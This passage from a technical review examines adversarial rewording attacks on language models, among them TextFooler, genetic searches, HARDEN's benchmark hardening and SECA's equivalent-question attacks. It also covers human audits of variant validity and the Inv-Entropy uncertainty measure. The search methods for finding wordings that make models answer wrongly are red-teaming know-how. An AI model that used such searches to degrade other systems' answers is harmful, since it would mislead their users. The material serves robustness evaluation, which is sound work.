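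Morris and colleagues asked judges whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They argue against asking about similarity, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. The 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler, a greedy attack, averaged 3.28, both well below 4 (agree). In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

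In a later and much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 short reviews, some unaltered and some altered by nine attacks. Participants labelled each review, judged whether a computer had altered it, and rated from 1 to 4 how well some of the altered reviews preserved the original meaning. The table gives the overall results and those for six of the attacks.

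| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| TextFooler (greedy) | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA (faster version of the 2018 attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS (WordNet synonyms) | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
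| BAE (masked language model) | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Participants mislabelled 28 per cent of the altered reviews and 11 per cent of the unaltered ones, so rewording accounts for about 17 percentage points of the error rate. Mislabelling rates for the two genetic attacks did not differ significantly from the rate for unaltered reviews, which partly supports the 2018 result. But readers still suspected about half of the reviews from these attacks.

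The number of altered words had no clear effect on whether participants chose the correct label, but they found reviews with more changes less clear and more suspicious. A cap on edits may therefore improve naturalness more than validity. The survey included only reviews that had fooled a classifier and deliberately balanced different amounts of rewording, so its percentages don't show how often an ordinary search produces bad variants.

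Rewording is probably more likely to spoil a question than a review, because one word can change a precise answer. Evidence from a wider range of tasks comes from metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that only 62 per cent of 967 apparent failures by language models were real when checked manually. Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. Others arose when an automatic comparison counted two correct outputs as different. For example, both "singer" and "author" can correctly describe David Bowie's relation to "Space Oddity", but the comparison may count the difference as a failure.

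### How stricter checks affect success rates

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and changed sentences, and they rejected any change that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect. These limits are far stricter than GAAP's stopping threshold, although different embedding models need different limits.

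The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent across five datasets. On the three datasets that people judged, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. On short film reviews, readers correctly told real texts from altered ones 59 per cent of the time, down from 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

The limit on swapped words had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate rose again to between 53 and 87 per cent. Removing the limit on sentences raised the rate to between 23 and 45 per cent, while removing the grammar check made little difference. The choice of search mattered much less. Under the full set of limits, a genetic search succeeded on 12.0 per cent of short reviews and the greedy search on 10.6 per cent.

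Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. Many earlier successes depended on bad substitutions, but the new success rate is not a reliable measure of robustness either. Strict limits discard some valid rewordings, which may include ones that would have fooled the model, and let some bad ones through. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* points out that the stricter attack often changes only the form of a verb, because different forms of a verb have very similar embeddings and LanguageTool misses most of the resulting errors.

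### When people and the automatic check disagree

Kumaran and colleagues compared HARDEN's correctness check, a majority vote of three calls to a language model, with human judgment. They selected 40 rewritten cases, half based on financial reports and half on medical abstracts. The check had accepted 20 of these cases and rejected the other 20. Three people who worked in the relevant field reviewed each case, with the changes highlighted, and said whether the expected answer still held. A majority of the reviewers accepted 39 of the 40 cases, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected.

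This result alone doesn't show whether the check had rejected 19 good cases or the participants had missed up to 19 bad ones. Kumaran and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 25 financial cases, most of them deliberately broken. Co-authors labelled the cases and agreed on 21, and the check matched 18 of those 21 labels. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from 65 to 95 per cent.

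In the second test, 15 of the check's 16 rejections were right, which suggests that the participants in the first study had missed many real faults. But the check was better at finding obvious faults than subtle ones. It caught all ten that a language model had introduced and five of the seven that people had written by hand, missing a mismatched location and a shifted time period. It rejected one good case because a table header had changed. Every call to the model made the same three errors, so taking a vote among the calls didn't help.

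The participants also struggled to judge realism. They accepted 60 per cent of both the genuine financial cases and those written by GPT-3.5, an old and much weaker model. The automatic check accepted 90 per cent of the genuine cases and none of the GPT-3.5 cases. On medical cases, the participants and the check agreed 85 per cent of the time, mainly because both accepted nearly everything.

Neither kind of judge is therefore reliable enough to use alone. People need enough time and knowledge to work out the answer, and the tester needs to include cases with known faults to check whether they are working it out.

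### Auditing a sample by hand

A practical audit has five steps:

1. Separate the variants that changed the target model's answer from those that did not, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Mix in some unaltered questions and some variants with known faults. Hide the target model's answers from the reviewers.
3. Show each variant alone. Ask the reviewer to answer it, using reference works if necessary, to list any other correct answers, and to say whether a person might have written it.
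4. Show the original question next to the variant and ask whether the changes preserve its meaning.
5. Use two reviewers for each variant and a third to settle disagreements. Replace any reviewer who regularly accepts the known faults.

Asking reviewers to answer the question makes them do more than compare two similar sentences. It should also reveal extra answers, such as Jimmy Connors, that a yes-or-no question about Watson would miss.

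The tester can then remove invalid variants from the result. Suppose 30 of 100 answers change, and the reviewers find 20 invalid variants, which account for 15 of the changes. The rate on valid variants is

(30 − 15) / (100 − 20) = 15/80 ≈ 19%

Reviewing only the changed answers would give 15 out of 100, which is too low because the total would still include five invalid variants that didn't change the answer.

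For a larger test, let c be the share of all variants that changed the answer, v₁ the valid share of those variants, and v₀ the valid share of the rest. The corrected rate is

c·v₁ / (c·v₁ + (1 − c)·v₀)

If 300 of 1,000 answers change, the tester might review 100 variants whose answers changed and 100 whose answers did not, and find that 50 of the first group and 93 of the second are valid. The formula gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.651), again about 19 per cent.

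A result of 15 out of 80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 29 per cent if the variants are independent. Nine variants of one question are not independent, because a model that doesn't know the answer may fail on several of them. The tester should resample whole questions at random many times, recalculate the rate each time, and report the range of the middle 95 per cent of results.

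With GAAP, the tester can audit one random sample of all the variants and use it to calculate each model's rate on the valid ones. A steered search needs a separate audit for each model.

If there are too many variants to review by hand, the tester can use a language-model judge and correct for its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate a judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. If the judge passes a share p of all variants, the estimated share that is valid is

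(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of valid variants that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of invalid ones that it rejects. A judge that passes 80 per cent of variants, with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.60, implies that about 73 per cent are valid. The tester should make this estimate separately for changed and unchanged answers, with hand-labelled samples from both, because the judge may make different errors in each group.

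*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.15, if the judge passes 90 per cent of variants, the corrected estimate is that 50 per cent are valid. If it passes 91 per cent, the estimate rises to 60 per cent. With a judge this weak, reviewing a smaller set of variants entirely by hand is more reliable.

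## Turning the answers into a measure of robustness or uncertainty

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is the share of original questions the target model answers correctly minus the share of reworded variants it answers correctly. Calculating it requires only the text of the replies and an answer key, so it suits black-box tests such as *MultiQ&A* (2025), which measures the robustness of answers, mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo, through the model's external interface.

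A drop in accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because some changes cancel out. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly. When the tester rewords each question once, the model gets 12 of those 80 wrong, gets six of the other 20 right, and swaps one wrong answer for another on five more. Accuracy falls by only six points, from 80 to 74 per cent, although 23 answers have changed. The share of changed answers is therefore a better guide to stability, and testers can calculate it without an answer key. However, it counts a corrected mistake in the same way as a new one.

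Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. It suits a tester who wants to know whether any permitted wording causes an error. Adding variants can lower this figure but never raise it, so results are comparable only if each question has the same number of variants. The measure is also very sensitive to invalid variants. If one variant in ten is invalid, 61 per cent of questions with nine variants will have at least one invalid variant. The correction in the previous section doesn't work for worst-case accuracy, because it applies to rates over all variants.

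### The resampling baseline

Random variation in the model's answers can look like an effect of the wording. Suppose a model gives a random wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. The chance of at least one wrong answer to nine variants is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

A tester who asks the original question and each variant once would report that accuracy falls from 95 per cent on the original questions to 63 per cent in the worst case, even though the wording has had no effect.

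The remedy is to ask the original question nine times as well and apply the same rule to those answers. The model then scores 63 per cent on both the original and the reworded questions, and the apparent effect disappears. Every measure in this section needs a resampling baseline of this kind.

The share of answers that change under rewording also needs to be compared with the share that change when the same question is repeated. If a model gives answer k with probability pₖ, two separate replies to the same question differ with probability 1 − Σₖ pₖ². For a model that answers "Watson" 95 per cent of the time and "Nicklaus" the rest, this is 9.5 per cent. If 10 per cent of that model's answers change under rewording, the tester has found almost no effect from the rewording itself.

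Taking the majority of five answers to each version helps when random errors are rare. In the first example, it cuts the chance of a false alarm over nine variants from 37 to about 1 per cent. It doesn't help when the model is unsure. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong in 32 per cent of cases, and there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of nine variants fails. The tester still has to run the original question through the same procedure.

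### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. For answers with probabilities pₖ, it is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model always gives the same answer, H is 0. Two equally likely answers give ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and ten give ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, applies this formula to repeated answers to one question. It first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Tom Watson" and "Watson" count as one. Because it doesn't reword the question, it is a resampling baseline.

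Entropy's weakness is that it ignores which answer is most common. Suppose the correct answer is "Watson". A model that replies "Watson" 18 times out of 20 and "Nicklaus" twice is usually right, and one that replies "Nicklaus" 18 times and "Watson" twice is usually wrong, but both have an entropy of 0.325. Rewording the question may distinguish them if the second model's mistake depends on the exact wording and the first model's knowledge doesn't.

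A tester with several answers to each version can calculate how much of the spread comes from the wording. The tester computes the entropy of all the answers pooled together, then subtracts the average of the entropies for the individual versions. If the model always answers "Watson" to five versions and always answers "Nicklaus" to the other five, the pooled entropy is 0.69 nats and the entropy within each version is 0, so all of the spread comes from the wording. If the model instead picks between the two names at random for every version, both figures are 0.69 and the difference is 0.

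Song and colleagues make a similar distinction. Rewording captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from information the model lacks, while repeated answers capture aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from random sampling. The division is only approximate, because a model that has no information about golf might give a random name each time, which would show up as sampling noise.

### Lemma 2.1 and its condition

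The formal argument for rewording is Lemma 2.1, the formula from the opening section. For a model g and a truth f, Var[g(x′)] / σ² is roughly ‖∇g(x₀)‖² · sin²θ, with an error that shrinks in proportion to σ or faster. The model g must be smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, and the gradients of f and g must both be nonzero at x₀. Most importantly, the edits must leave the truth unchanged, at least for small steps.

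The proof builds this last condition into the way it moves from x₀. It takes a random step z with standard deviation σ in every direction and removes the part that would change f:

x′ = x₀ + z − (z · u)u

where u is the gradient of f, scaled to length 1. Only the part of ∇g at right angles to u can now affect the result, and its length is ‖∇g‖ sin θ. Squaring this gives the variance, apart from the small error due to the curvature of g.

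Without the removal, x′ = x₀ + z and the scaled variance becomes

‖∇g‖² = ‖∇g‖² sin²θ + ‖∇g‖² cos²θ

The first term on the right is the inconsistency that the tester wants to measure. The second is the model's response to edits that change the true answer, and a good model should respond to those edits. For a perfect model g = f, so θ is zero and the first term is zero, but the second equals ‖∇f‖², which the lemma requires to be greater than zero.

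Suppose, for example, that f has a slope of 2 at x₀, and a flawed model has a slope of 1 at an angle of 60 degrees to f. If the edits preserve the truth, the perfect model has a variance of 0 and the flawed one 0.75. Unrestricted edits raise these variances to 4 and 1, so the perfect model misleadingly looks four times as uncertain as the flawed one.

The lemma's condition that f has a gradient also fits poorly with questions that have a single answer. The correct answer remains "Watson" through every small rewording until some edit changes it to another answer. The lemma doesn't describe functions like this, which stay constant and then jump. It therefore supports rewording by analogy, and the analogy holds only while the variants keep the same correct answer.

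### Building Inv-Entropy from two similarity matrices

Inv-Entropy starts from a list of questions, x₀ to xₙ, and a matching list of answers, y₀ to yₙ. Using the similarity score a, the tester makes one matrix for the questions and one for the answers, and scales each row to add up to 1:

Pₓ[i, j] = a(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σₖ a(xᵢ, xₖ)

P_y[i, j] = a(yᵢ, yⱼ) / Σₖ a(yᵢ, yₖ)

Song and colleagues treat each matrix as a random walk, in which a step from i to j is more likely the more similar the two texts are. They then join the walks. Starting at answer j, the walk first steps to a similar answer k, then moves from question k to a similar question i. The chance of ending at question i is

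P(xᵢ | yⱼ) = Σₖ P_y[j, k] · Pₓ[k, i]

They read this as the probability that question xᵢ lies behind answer yⱼ, which is why they call the measure inverse. Inv-Entropy uses only the cases where the walk ends at the number it started from:

H = −Σᵢ P(xᵢ | yᵢ) ln P(xᵢ | yᵢ)

For example, suppose ten questions have a similarity of 0.9 between each pair and 1 between each question and itself. Each row of the question matrix then adds up to 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 before scaling. If all the answers are identical, the first step is equally likely to land on any of the ten numbers, so the walk returns to its starting number with probability 0.1. Inv-Entropy is then 10 × 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

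If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0, the first step has to stay where it is. The chance of returning is now 1/9.1 ≈ 0.110, and Inv-Entropy rises to 2.43. The table adds other question similarities and a case where the answers have a similarity of 0.5 to one another:

| Similarity of questions | Identical answers | Answers with similarity 0.5 | Answers with similarity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
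| 1.0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 3.10 |

Inv-Entropy has a wider range when the questions are more varied. If the similarity model scores the variants as identical, Inv-Entropy is 2.30 whatever the tested model answers, so a set full of duplicates gives the tester very little information. The middle column is more realistic for rescaled cosines, because a score of 0 would require the answers' embeddings to point in exactly opposite directions. On that scale, even completely unrelated answers to close variants raise the value only from 2.30 to 2.31.

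The scale also makes scores hard to compare between questions. If a model gives equally scattered answers to two questions, it will look more uncertain about the one whose variants differ more. A tester can reduce this effect by calculating Inv-Entropy for the same questions with identical answers and again with wholly different answers, then measuring where the real value falls between those two results. In the middle column, this gives 0.09 for questions with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.12 for those with a similarity of 0.5, which are much closer to each other than the raw increases are.

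With only two questions, the order reverses. At a question similarity of 0.9, identical answers give 0.69 and wholly different ones give 0.68. This happens because −p ln p rises until p reaches 1/e ≈ 0.37 and then falls. With ten questions, the chance of returning goes from 0.10 to 0.11 or 0.18, where the function is still rising. With two, it goes from 0.50 to 0.53, where the function is falling. The order can also reverse with ten questions if their similarity is below roughly 0.04. Rescaled cosines are unlikely to be that small, but entailment scores can be.

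Inv-Entropy also differs from entropy in the usual sense because its ten probabilities come from ten different distributions and needn't add up to 1. It can therefore reach 3.10, while the entropy of ten outcomes is at most 2.30. The standard conditional entropy, which averages the entropy of each full distribution, would rank identical and wholly different answers the other way round. At a question similarity of 0.5, it is 2.30 for identical answers and 2.27 for wholly different ones, because identical answers give no information about which question the model received. Inv-Entropy is better understood as a score for how strongly the walk returns to its starting point, and it usually rises when the answers vary more.

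To allow for chance variation, Song and colleagues pick one of the five replies to each version at random, calculate Inv-Entropy, and average the results of 30 such draws. Repeating the draw requires no further queries.

### Whether reweighting handles drift

Song and colleagues rely on their similarity weights to handle variants that have drifted from the original question. A question receives a higher probability when several similar question-and-answer pairs support it.

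However, the weighting can increase the effect of drift on the final score. Suppose nine versions of the golf question have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and a tenth, which contains "triple crown", has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. A model that answers "Watson" to all ten has an Inv-Entropy of 2.297. If it answers "Trevino" to the drifted version, and the two names have a similarity of 0, the value rises to 2.437.

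If a faithful version replaces the drifted one, so that all ten questions have a similarity of 0.9, and the model wrongly answers "Trevino" to one of them, Inv-Entropy rises only from 2.303 to 2.316. The changed answer to the drifted question, which may well be reasonable, therefore adds ten times as much to the score as a plain error on a faithful one. A drifted question has few close neighbours, so a walk that starts there is more likely to return, which raises the score.

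The problem grows when several variants drift to the same new meaning. For example, five versions might ask about Watson and five about someone else, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.5 between them. A model that answers both questions correctly scores 2.65, while one that gives the same two names five times each, but matches them to the questions almost at random, scores 2.33 and so looks more certain.

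This matters less when the paraphrases are good, because nearly every changed answer then reflects real uncertainty. GAAP deliberately produces more distant variants, so a tester who uses it with Inv-Entropy should first remove invalid variants rather than rely on the weights.

### How well Inv-Entropy predicts errors

Song and colleagues tested Inv-Entropy on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small or old by current standards. Besides TriviaQA and MMLU, they used SciQ (science exam questions), Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google) and GSM8K (school maths word problems).

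Their main metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered wrongly has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen question it answered correctly, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect measure gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that Inv-Entropy can exceed the normal maximum for an entropy.

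The main results use nine paraphrases from ChatGPT per question, without GAAP:

| Dataset | GPT-3.5: semantic entropy | GPT-3.5: Inv-Entropy | LLaMA: semantic entropy | LLaMA: Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| SciQ | 0.679 | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.702 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.703 | 0.612 | 0.631 |
| MMLU | 0.518 | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.601 |
| GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.511 | 0.582 |

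Inv-Entropy has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all ten comparisons, but the standard deviations are large. With GPT-3.5, they range from 0.041 to 0.060 for Inv-Entropy. For LLaMA on GSM8K, its AUROC is 0.582 ± 0.118, which is within one standard deviation of guessing (0.5). Because both measures score the same questions, a proper test would resample the questions and calculate the difference between the two AUROCs each time, which can't be done from the separate error bars.

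Song and colleagues also used GPT-3.5-Turbo to score answers by whether they meant the same as the reference, except on MMLU, where they used exact matching. In half of the experiments, the model was therefore grading its own answers.

The choice of similarity model noticeably affects the results. On MMLU with GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy scores 0.780 with DeBERTa, which the main comparison uses, but only 0.634 with the larger of the two SBERT models. On SciQ, it scores higher with the larger SBERT model (0.806) than with DeBERTa (0.740). Song and colleagues describe the overall gap between similarity models as modest, which understates the difference on MMLU.

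Using fewer replies per version would save many queries and lower the AUROC only slightly. With the larger SBERT model on TriviaQA, two replies per version (20 queries per question) gave an AUROC of 0.812, and six (60 queries) gave 0.820. On SciQ, the figures were 0.794 and 0.806. Another table lists 0.772 for TriviaQA with the same similarity model and the default of five replies, which is hard to reconcile with 0.815 for four replies and 0.820 for six. A different measure has exactly 0.772 with six replies, so two columns have probably been mixed up.

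Using one random draw of the replies is riskier than averaging several. On MMLU, the AUROC was 0.604 with one draw, 0.762 with the average of five and 0.780 with the average of 30. Extra draws take computing time but no extra queries, so there is no reason to use only a few.

Inv-Entropy measures uncertainty but does not give a probability of error. Song and colleagues converted it into one with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as uncertainty rises. To do the same, a tester needs questions with known answers and should check the resulting probabilities on other questions.

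### Comparison with resampling at different temperatures

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a low temperature, repeated answers to one question are often identical, so resampling has little to measure. Song and colleagues varied it with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, using the smaller SBERT model, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Measure | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
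|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| LexSim | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| LUQ | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.827 | 0.810 |

LexSim and LUQ also compare repeated answers to the original question. LexSim measures how much the answers' words overlap, while LUQ was designed for long texts. Inv-Entropy performs much better than all three at the lowest temperature, but LUQ matches it at the highest. Much of the advantage of rewording may therefore come from adding variation that a low temperature suppresses, and raising the temperature is a simpler way to get some of that variation.

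The two aren't fully interchangeable, because a higher temperature also changes which answers are wrong. A useful further test would be to take the answer at temperature 0.3 and measure uncertainty from repeated answers at 1.4, using as many queries as Inv-Entropy does.

The table also gives reason to doubt the TriviaQA gap in the main results, which may compare the two methods at different temperatures. The main figure for semantic entropy, 0.579, is the same as its result at a temperature of 0.3. But Inv-Entropy's default result with the smaller SBERT model, 0.792, is close to its result at 0.7 and far from the 0.870 at 0.3. If the main comparison did mix the two temperatures, the fair figure for semantic entropy would be 0.679, and Inv-Entropy's lead would shrink from 0.209 to 0.109.

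One of the other baselines, kernel language entropy, has an AUROC of 0.155 at a temperature of 1.4. A useless measure would score about 0.5, so this one separates right from wrong answers well but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give 0.845, higher than Inv-Entropy's 0.810. The most likely explanation is an error in the baseline's setup.

Song and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key, Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty. It is the share of questions for which the uncertainty score rises at every increase in temperature. On TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy was higher at a temperature of 1.4 than at 0.3 for 93 per cent of questions, against 26 per cent for semantic entropy. Inv-Entropy rose at all three steps between those temperatures for 19 per cent of questions, against 4 per cent for semantic entropy. A score that varied at random would get 50 per cent on the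 first comparison and 4 per cent on the second. On GSM8K, LUQ did better than Inv-Entropy over all three steps, with 37 per cent against 31.

This test favours measures with finely graded values because it counts a tie as a failure. Semantic entropy often stays at exactly 0 because all the answers agree. A high result shows that a measure responds to added randomness, which is a weaker property than picking out wrong answers.

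Song and colleagues say that they sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset, but their results suggest that the experiments used about 100. Many of the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 98. For example, 22.45, 27.55 and 38.78 per cent are 22, 27 and 38 out of 98. The error bars also fit the smaller sample much better. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.79 should have a standard deviation of about 0.02 with 1,000 questions and 0.06 with 100, and the reported figure is 0.054.

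### The evidence for GAAP

Only one chart compares GAAP with ChatGPT's paraphrases. It covers three datasets, both target models and several similarity models, but uses only Inv-Entropy as the measure. Song and colleagues write that GAAP "consistently improves AUROC", but they don't give the size of the gain in the text or tables. With standard deviations of around 0.05, a gain of 0.05 on one dataset could easily be due to chance.

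GAAP did better in all six comparisons, which is some evidence that it helps. If it made no difference, GAAP would do better in all of six independent comparisons one time in 64. But the two models may have received the same questions and variants, so the comparisons may not be independent. If we count only the three datasets, the chance is one in eight.

No experiment isolates the effect of GAAP's genetic algorithm, because Song and colleagues don't run GAAP without crossover or compare it with random WordNet edits. Since GAAP's selection is weak, random edits that change the same number of words might do just as well. The gain over paraphrases could come from the greater variety of the questions, which widens the scale of Inv-Entropy. In that case, any method that produced equally varied questions would have the same gain.

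A higher AUROC doesn't show that the variants kept the original question's meaning. A model that reliably answers questions about Watson may give the same answer despite the word "driver", while a less reliable model may switch to a racing driver. The faulty variant then helps to predict which model is wrong about the original question. Such a variant can be a useful stress test, but the changed answer isn't evidence that the model answers equivalent questions differently.

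A fair test would use the same questions and the same number of queries for five sets of inputs:

1. variants from GAAP;
2. variants from GAAP without crossover;
3. random WordNet edits with the same distribution of edit counts;
4. paraphrases from a language model;
5. repeated copies of the original question.

The last set needs a different measure, such as semantic entropy, because Inv-Entropy can't vary when all the questions are identical. The tester should also repeat the comparison on valid variants only. Such a test could detect AUROC differences down to about 0.1 with 100 questions and about 0.04 with 1,000.

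### Rival measures

Song and colleagues also define other measures from the same two matrices, including one that compares the overall distributions of questions and answers and one that takes the highest probability of an answer given its own question. On TriviaQA with GPT-3.5 and the smaller SBERT model, these score 0.833 and 0.835, against 0.792 for Inv-Entropy. They are also slightly ahead on MMLU, but Inv-Entropy leads on SciQ. The inverse direction, from answers to questions, usually helps. On TriviaQA with the same SBERT model, a version that predicts answers from questions scores only 0.666. With DeBERTa the two directions are almost equal, at 0.786 and 0.788.

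Inv-Entropy's main outside rival is SPUQ, a 2024 method that also rewords the prompt. Song and colleagues report that SPUQ halved expected calibration error on average. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of a set of answers and 70 per cent of them are right, the gap for that set is 20 points. Calibration error and AUROC measure different things, so SPUQ's result can't be compared directly with Inv-Entropy's AUROC of 0.788.

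SPUQ isn't among the seven outside baselines in the experiments, and none of the seven rewords the question. Five compare repeated answers, one asks the model for its confidence as a percentage, and one asks it whether its answer is true. The results therefore support rewording combined with Inv-Entropy over those baselines, but they don't show how much the formula contributes. A simple comparison, which the experiments omit, would be to pool the answers to the same reworded questions, group them by meaning, and calculate their ordinary entropy. If that predicts errors as well as Inv-Entropy does, the tester doesn't need the two matrices.

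## What such tests have shown about language models

In tests with many kinds of rewording, large language models have lost anywhere from almost none to more than half of their accuracy. The loss depends mostly on how much the edits change the question and on whether a search selected those edits for lowering the model's accuracy.

### HARDEN's search for harder cases

Kumaran and colleagues produced the largest recent losses with HARDEN. They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 200 cases from each of three professional benchmarks. FinQA requires calculations from company reports. PubMedQA contains research questions about medical abstracts, answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". In ContractNLI, the model must decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

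A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, first studies the cases and lists eight to eleven ways to make them harder. For FinQA these include abbreviating table labels, adding similar rows and moving a fact into a footnote. The search then runs for four generations:

1. Claude writes 11 variants of the current parent, applying a chosen kind of difficulty to each. The program favours kinds that have worked before and that it hasn't yet used on this case.
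2. The program discards variants that fail checks on correctness, realism or format.
3. The target model answers each remaining variant ten times. The program keeps the five variants with the lowest accuracy and breaks ties in favour of more varied answers.
4. The lowest-scoring variant becomes the next parent.

If no valid variant has a lower score than the original case, the original stays in the dataset.

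HARDEN keeps the genetic algorithm's mutation, fitness and generations. It drops crossover because each variant has only one parent, and it drops roulette-wheel selection because the best variant always becomes that parent. Claude's rewriting replaces WordNet. The result is close to a greedy search in which a single step can rewrite a whole passage.

The table shows accuracy before and after the search, in per cent:

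| Benchmark | 35 billion | 122 billion | 397 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 71.6 → 49.4 | 72.4 → 59.6 | 73.8 → 60.5 |
| PubMedQA | 76.1 → 50.4 | 77.7 → 33.5 | 76.8 → 37.9 |
| ContractNLI | 70.5 → 53.8 | 72.9 → 54.3 | 71.4 → 60.0 |

The average fall was 22.7 percentage points, and HARDEN made 52.4 per cent of the cases harder. Kumaran and colleagues also had Claude rewrite each case once, without seeing the target model's answers. This made only 12.7 per cent of cases harder, or 13.3 per cent when Claude could search the web.

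The single rewrites mostly lengthened or paraphrased the text. One replaced "15 degrees head-down tilt" with a longer description of the same position. On PubMedQA, accuracy rose by about four points after these rewrites, and by nearly six with web access.

However, HARDEN gets up to 44 attempts per case, while the baseline gets only one. A fairer baseline would have Claude write 44 separate variants of the original case and keep the one with the worst result. That would show whether building on earlier variants works better than just trying many.

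The search also tends to pick variants that scored low by chance. Kumaran and colleagues don't describe retesting the winning variants with fresh answers, so the low scores that got them selected probably also count in the results. Suppose a model is right 93 per cent of the time on every variant. If 44 variants were each scored on ten answers, the lowest score would still average about 72 per cent. On FinQA, the middle-sized model's accuracy on the hardened cases fell from 93 to 68 per cent, only slightly below that. On PubMedQA, the largest model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 30.7 per cent, but chance would explain a fall only to about 75. Noise may therefore explain part of the FinQA effect, but it can't explain most of the PubMedQA effect.

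Some of the remaining effect may come from faulty variants, since HARDEN's correctness check missed subtle errors when people tested it.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that HARDEN remains effective as models grow, because the average fall was about the same for the largest model as for the smallest. But the search hardened only 245 of 600 cases for the largest model, compared with 342 for the smallest and 367 for the middle one. The three models also had almost the same accuracy on the original cases, so the experiment shows little about whether more capable models resist HARDEN better.

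All three models ran with their reasoning mode off, although the FinQA and PubMedQA prompts still let them work step by step before answering. In a pilot with 15 original cases per benchmark, turning reasoning mode on made no consistent difference. Nobody has measured whether it would help on the hardened cases.

Many of HARDEN's edits leave the question unchanged. One variant added formal recitals and addresses to a contract without changing the operative clauses, and the largest model's accuracy on it fell from 100 to 30 per cent. Such results are better evidence of how well models handle realistic documents than of how well they understand reworded questions.

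### Equivalent questions and false answers

SECA is a closer test of wording because it changes only the question. Liang and colleagues ran it on 347 MMLU questions for which all seven of their target models gave the correct option the highest probability. In each round, GPT-4.1-Nano writes three rewordings of each current candidate, and GPT-4.1-Mini rejects those it judges not equivalent. The search keeps the three most damaging candidates and runs for up to 30 rounds.

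An attack succeeds if the target model picks a wrong option and then gives an explanation that is false or misrepresents the question. The table shows the share of questions with at least one success in 30 trials:

| Target model | Original question | SECA's rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 3 billion parameters | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 10.2% | 36.9% |

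Even a 5 per cent error rate gives a 79 per cent chance of at least one error in 30 replies, so the column for the original question is the baseline for resampling. The effect of the rewording is the difference from that baseline, which is 18 to 32 points.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano failed on fewer than 10 per cent of the original questions in most subjects. SECA's rewordings raised these failure rates by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects, but by less in law, philosophy, chemistry and machine learning. Liang and colleagues suggest that rewording is less likely to make models fail on questions that mainly require recall than on those that require reasoning.

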